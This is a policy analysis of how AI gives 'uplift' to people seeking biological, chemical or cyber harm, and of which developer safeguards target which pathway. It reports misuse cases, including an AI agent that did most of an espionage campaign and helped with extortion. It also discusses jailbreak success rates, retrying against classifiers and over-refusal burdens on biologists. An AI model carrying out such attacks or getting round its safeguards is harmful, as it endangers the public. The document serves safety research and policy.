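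Effort can also fall while results improve. In *Beyond Access*, statistics students with guided AI reported less practice time than those without AI, yet did better when they worked alone. On simple tasks, however, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI more often than people predicted they would, and found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. Participants' own accounts of how much they relied on AI, or how much work it saved them, are therefore a poor substitute for logs.

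There is less evidence on willingness to start. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, reports that people who adopt AI tend to be more confident that they can launch a business, and that this confidence predicts stronger intentions to do so. The review suggests that AI may make unfamiliar tasks look manageable. But ambitious people may also be quicker to adopt AI, which would produce the same association even if AI made nobody more confident. Active Site's finding that more AI users began the laboratory tasks avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned, but they were choosing how to spend hours they were already being paid for.

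### What records of real misuse contain

Developers' threat reports and police or court accounts cover people who actually had harmful aims. They describe what kinds of help those people sought, but they can't show how much difference that help made.

In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini model mainly for research, fixing code, and writing and translating content. Google judged that the hackers had become more productive without gaining new capabilities. OpenAI reported similarly in October 2025 that malicious users were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster.

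Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a larger role for AI. One criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and let the agent help decide which data to take and how to word the demands. Another was selling ransomware that Anthropic judged they could not have built or debugged without AI. In November 2025 the company reported an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions.

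In the terms used for uplift trials, the hackers in Google's report sought knowledge and troubleshooting, the ransomware seller depended on troubleshooting, and the espionage group delegated work to the AI. The developers may disagree about whether AI gives attackers new capabilities partly because they described people with different levels of skill. A trained government hacker has less to gain from basic help than a criminal who can't program.

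Official accounts of AI use in physical attacks mostly describe requests for information. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the model had provided warnings and information already available online. A federal complaint filed after the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 described similar questions to an AI chat program. Both attackers died, so investigators could not ask them whether the answers had made any difference. The Las Vegas attacker was in the US special forces and may already have had relevant training.

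None of these records shows what would have happened without AI. A chat log shows what someone asked and received, and perhaps that they were struggling, but not what they would have done with a search engine or a more skilled accomplice. Anthropic's judgement about the ransomware seller may well be right, but it is an inference from one person's behaviour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes a similar point about workplaces. Employees who adopt AI may be more motivated than those who don't, so if they also perform better, AI may not be the reason. Criminals who take up new tools early may likewise be more determined than those who don't.

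Records of real misuse also include only the cases that someone detected and reported. A developer sees only what happens on its own service, notices some kinds of misuse more easily than others, and chooses which cases to publish. It gets no logs from open-weight models running on private computers. Police look for AI use after an attack or an arrest, so they rarely learn about people who asked a chatbot for help and then gave up. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or more people using AI for everything.

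Records of real misuse are weakest as evidence about motivation, because everyone in them had already decided to act, or at least to ask. The log of someone whom AI encouraged can look the same as the log of someone who would have gone ahead anyway.

### Was skill or intent missing?

Zhang and colleagues call specialised expertise and tacit knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. They cite Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which uses the history of state and terrorist programmes to argue that know-how and good management were harder to obtain than materials or written instructions.

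The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a determined group whose attempts at biological weapons failed. It had money, members with scientific training and a clear wish to kill, and its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. Aum evidently didn't lack confidence or persistence, so an assistant that only encouraged its members would have added little, but one that could correct their mistakes might have helped them a great deal.

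Such cases can't show how often a lack of skill stopped an attack, and they are even weaker evidence about a lack of confidence. Historians can study a programme that failed, but the people most open to encouragement, those who considered an attack and decided it was beyond them, usually leave nothing to study.

The contrary view is that attacks meant to cause mass death are rare more because few people want to carry them out than because few have the skill. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued in 1975 that terrorists wanted a large audience rather than a high death toll, though he later concluded that some groups wanted both. Many thousands of people have advanced training in microbiology, and hardly any have used it to kill. The US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If so, the attacker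 already had the skill, and his intent set him apart from his colleagues.

Much of the evidence fits both views. An attacker who chooses a gun or a vehicle over a biological weapon may not want a catastrophe, or may know they couldn't cause one.

Even if intent is scarcer than skill, skill still matters, because an attack requires both. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm and that 100,000 people have the skill to do it. On average, 0.1 people would have both. If AI gave the same skill to 10 million people, 10 would have both, even though nobody had become more malicious. This assumes that intent is equally common among skilled and unskilled people. If it is rarer among trained scientists, perhaps because teachers and colleagues observe them for years, the increase would be larger.

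The calculation also treats intent as fixed. Someone with a vague wish to do harm may never form a plan because success seems impossible. An assistant that made success seem possible could lead that person to try. Trials with volunteers can't detect that change, and threat reports only cover what happens after it.

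## What pathway evidence could tell the designers of mitigations

Developers control much of what a model will do for its users, though not what those users want. A developer might remove dangerous facts from a model, interrupt long troubleshooting sessions, close the accounts of people who threaten violence, or reserve its most capable agents for users it has vetted. Each measure assumes that AI helps in a particular way, but the rules for when a developer must act are mostly based on how much a model helps, not how it helps.

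### Thresholds based on the total effect

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons at models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

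| Developer | Whom the model helps | How much help crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
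| Google | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

All three thresholds describe a total effect, so a model could cross them by supplying facts, troubleshooting or doing the work. But OpenAI's wording concerns what people become able to do, while Google's concerns expected harm. Expected harm also depends on how many people try, so a model that only encouraged more attempts could in principle cross Google's threshold.

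None of the thresholds includes a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. A trial can estimate how many more people succeed with AI, but the developer still has to decide how large an increase is unacceptable.

The higher thresholds are more specific about how a model helps. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The second condition is about delegation, as are both of OpenAI's Critical conditions for cybersecurity. In September 2026, the company judged that its Astra model had met those cybersecurity conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases that judgement on benchmarks and expert-led tests of the model, which suit a threshold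 about what a model can do without a person guiding it.

A model meets Anthropic's higher threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. In its policy, Anthropic calls this scarce expertise the main barrier, so it already assumes that AI would help by supplying knowledge and planning. Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in May to more closely match the threat it had in mind.

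GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, lists the risk of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is another total effect. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it excludes information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The law therefore comes close to separating knowledge from planning, because its definition would exclude a model that only repeated public facts but might include one that helped someone apply them. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit the California law and the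 EU code.

When a model crosses a threshold, developers usually apply several safeguards at once. Google lists safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, rewards for people who report flaws, and the detection and patching of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Using several makes sense when nobody knows which pathway matters most, but each burdens legitimate users in its own way.

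### Removing facts and refusing questions

A developer that filters dangerous material out of the training data assumes that the model helps by supplying facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and made it harder to teach them later, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But general tests may not detect losses that would matter to an infectious disease researcher. The filtered models could also still reason about information from other sources, so filtering would do less to prevent help with planning.

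Refusals can block both facts and plans if the system recognises a request as dangerous. Developers train models to refuse and add classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". When the company tested an early version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts in 2025, the share that succeeded fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24 per cent more computing power.

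Biologists could face far more refusals than that small average suggests. If one request in a hundred concerned biology and all the extra refusals fell on those requests, the classifiers would refuse 38 per cent of them. This is an extreme case, but a developer would have to report refusals for biologists separately to show how far it is from the actual rate.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards may stop a smaller share of attackers than of requests, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice repeated ones, but this calculation shows why persistence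 matters even when a safeguard targets knowledge.

Most participants in one biology trial said safeguards had caused them little difficulty. Developers therefore need to measure how safeguards affect people as well as how often a model refuses test prompts.

### Monitoring conversations and limiting troubleshooting

Troubleshooting help from a model is often spread over a conversation. The person describes a failure, tries a suggestion and returns with the result, and each message may look harmless on its own. Developers who monitor whole conversations are trying to detect this kind of help.

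In October 2024, Anthropic outlined a system that would check messages as they were written and analyse them more thoroughly afterwards. A model that needs little compute would scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. In 2026 the company described newer classifiers that assess each answer in the context of the conversation, and reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on ordinary traffic. OpenAI has expanded the context its monitoring uses for accounts it considers high-risk.

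Some evidence supports the assumption that planning matters. Active Site's cell culture results fit the planning pathway best, and the AI Safety Institute thought in 2024 that coaching and troubleshooting were the main advantage models had over web search. But the tests of conversation monitoring measure whether a model produces harmful answers, not whether a novice who loses the model's help halfway through a task stays stuck.

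Limits on troubleshooting could also hinder specialists, who are thought to benefit a good deal from this kind of help. A general limit would mostly affect scientists whose ordinary experiments had failed. A limit on a few dangerous subjects would affect fewer people, but it would work only if the system could recognise those subjects from a partial description.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a different limit after their pilot at Los Alamos, in which a model refuses to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. They saw AI mislead volunteers about the equipment, and concluded that the interaction between AI, people and equipment was a likely point of failure and a possible place for controls.

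Their observations are a weak basis for that rule. Refusing to give the volunteers wrong instructions might only have spared them some confusion, although later models may give equipment advice worth blocking. Even then, a novice could turn to a manual or a video, and participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Students and technicians also need help with common equipment, so the rule would mostly hinder them. It would be easier to defend if a trial showed that people without these instructions failed more often even when they could search the web.

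### Acting on accounts and stated intent

A developer can close an account, restrict it or report its owner to the police. It can also have the model discourage a user who talks about hurting people, or refer them to sources of help. Discouraging the user works directly on motivation because it is meant to change their mind, whereas closing the account takes a tool away from someone who may already be determined.

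Neither has much public evidence behind it. OpenAI banned the account of the person responsible for the February 2026 shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the attack, but did not tell the police at the time. The case shows that a ban doesn't remove intent, but not whether a report to the police would have prevented the shootings or how often bans stop people.

Developers also have to distinguish the few users who mean what they say from novelists, researchers and people making bad jokes. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a detector flags every attacker but also one in every thousand other users. Among a million users, it would flag one attacker and about a thousand innocent people. Closing all the flagged accounts would be unfair to nearly all of their owners, and reporting them all would be worse.

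Developers can respond to weak signals with milder measures. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of risky requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, so a wrongly flagged user loses some help but keeps the account. The company hasn't said how often it misjudges an account.

These measures depend on people revealing their intentions, so they would miss anyone who did not, including someone the model had encouraged without either of them mentioning violence.

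### Limiting agents and verifying users

Limits on agents are based on the assumption that AI is dangerous because it can do the work itself. This assumption is well supported in cybersecurity, where agents solved all of RAND's challenges, including those that few people with chatbots had completed.

OpenAI has restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes the company's similar programme in biology, Rosalind Biodefense, which was announced in May 2026 and helps trusted developers build tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Verifying users lets an AI company give specialists more help without giving it to everyone, but people it hasn't approved must wait or do without.

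OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants. They can slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action that caused a pause, but if a company has built the model into its own software, the task stops.

Asking the user to approve an agent's actions can catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it does little to stop a malicious user, who would approve the harmful actions. In the university hacking contest, even ordinary contestants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the AI's suggestions. To prevent misuse, the developer has to control what the agent will do or who may use it.

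### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check the requested sequence and the customer before shipping the DNA. These checks work without any assumption about how AI might have helped a customer, whether through knowledge, planning or motivation.

In a 2025 test led by Microsoft researchers, updated screening software flagged about 97 per cent of the computer-generated designs that the researchers considered most likely to be dangerous. The test did not measure the proportion of attacks that the software would prevent. Legitimate customers may face delays and questions about their work, although the check should be brief for most orders.

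Screening DNA orders works only where suppliers do it, and it doesn't protect against threats that involve no ordered DNA, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Uplift trials provide little evidence about its value, because researchers usually supply the materials. A control outside the AI system, like this one, can be worth having even if AI doesn't help with the step it blocks.

### When the main pathway is the wrong place to intervene

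Blocking the pathway that accounts for most of the uplift could help less than expected, partly because people could switch to another model. An internet-only control group shows how people do with a search engine, but not what they would do if one model refused and another was available.

In the bicycle trial, the assistant added 20 repairs per hundred, and 7.5 of them came through knowledge if the regression was right. Suppose the developer blocked 90 per cent of the assistant's help with knowledge, but a third of the people affected got the same facts from another model. The measure would prevent 4.5 repairs per hundred, reducing uplift from 20 points to 15.5. That is a reduction of less than a quarter, although knowledge accounted for more than a third of the effect.

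Developers disagree about what substitution implies. When Google decides whether to release a model, it regards the extra risk as probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but it may accept the remaining risk because of what existing AI can already do. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, each release could look harmless while the total risk grew.

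Google writes that some safeguards will benefit society much less unless other developers adopt them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. Where free models are only months behind, blocking a pathway in one model may mainly delay misuse.

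Interactions between pathways also complicate the choice of where to intervene. In the earlier example about persistence, half of the uplift counted as a direct effect, yet all of it would have vanished if everyone had given up. Intervening on a pathway with a modest share of the uplift can therefore be very effective if other pathways depend on it, while intervening on one with a large share can achieve little if people easily replace the lost help or rely more on another kind.

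The shares may also change. The models Active Site tested gave novices bad advice about cloning, and newer models have corrected some of those mistakes. In cybersecurity, the move from chatbots to agents reduced how much users needed to understand. A developer that designed its safeguards around the 2025 trials could end up guarding a pathway that people no longer need. The results also may not apply to people unlike the participants. Refusing to explain basic facts might stop a novice but make no difference to a microbiologist who already knows them.

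Even an accurate share describes how the existing assistant worked, but a developer needs to know what will happen after it changes the assistant. The most direct test would compare people who have the safeguarded version with people who have the original. None of the trials described so far randomly assigned people to versions with and without safeguards, and the trials with safeguards differ from those without them in too many other ways to compare.

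### The objection that novices are the wrong people to study

Some biosecurity writers argue that novice trials measure the wrong risk. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they should benefit from a better model first. By the time novices can complete difficult laboratory work with AI, people with partial expertise may have been using it for years to solve the problems that held them back. On this view, novice trials would detect the risk late. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the probable anthrax attacker of 2001 were not novices.

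The usual reply is that there are far more novices. If, in round figures, there were 300 million novices and 200,000 people with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass harm, there would be on average 300 malicious novices and 0.2 malicious experts. If AI raised each malicious expert's chance of success by 10 percentage points, it would add 0.02 successful attacks on average. Raising each malicious novice's chance by about 0.007 percentage points, or one in 15,000, would add the same number.

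The calculation ignores differences in intent and in the damage each group might do, but it is a good reason not to dismiss novices. It is also a reason not to be reassured by a null result. A trial with 153 participants could not detect a change of one in 15,000, and a change that small among novices could matter as much as a large change among experts.

The claim that experts benefit first is plausible but not established. In the cybersecurity studies, novices sometimes seemed to gain more than experts and sometimes less, perhaps because the tasks differed in difficulty.

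Experts are also harder to study, because a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years' experience may have little in common. Critics of novice trials have suggested giving each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Researchers could then compare each expert's results with and without AI, but the tasks would have to be equally difficult, and practice on the first could affect performance on the second.

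The frameworks already cover trained people. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and OpenAI's Critical level in biology includes help to experts. But Anthropic has mostly used small exercises without a control group to test whether AI can replace specialists, so the evidence is weakest for the people these critics worry about most.

If trained people are the main danger, refusing to supply textbook facts would achieve less. Limits on specialised troubleshooting might achieve more, but they would also hinder research more. Verified access would be less reassuring too, because verification programmes are meant to admit scientists at respected laboratories, and the anthrax attacker would probably have qualified.

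### Whether a total effect is enough for a release decision

A developer could reasonably decide whether to release a model without knowing about pathways. If a trial shows that the model, with its safeguards in place, makes success at a dangerous task much more likely, the developer should hold it back whatever the reason. Random assignment is enough to estimate that total effect, whereas dividing it into pathways takes more participants and stronger assumptions. This approach fits Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which call for a strong argument from developers that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

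Romero-Severson and colleagues reply that uplift studies don't currently serve a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. This is only partly right as a description of company practice, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model at the High level, and a halt to development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate ones. But developers also decide which safeguards to add, which users to admit and which abilities to restrict, and a total effect doesn't help them choose.

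The total effect would settle a release decision if researchers had measured it precisely, in the right people, with the model and safeguards the developer planned to release. Developers seldom have that evidence because they usually release a model before anyone could finish a laboratory trial of it. They must therefore predict a new model's effect from trials of older ones, and the prediction depends on why the older models helped or failed to help.

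Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or more large trials to find out where in a procedure AI helps people, then turning those moments into benchmark questions with text, images and sound that developers could put to every new model. For instance, if novices failed because a model misread a description of a failed experiment, the benchmark could test whether the next model read it correctly. Someone would still have to check periodically that better answers led to better results in the lab.
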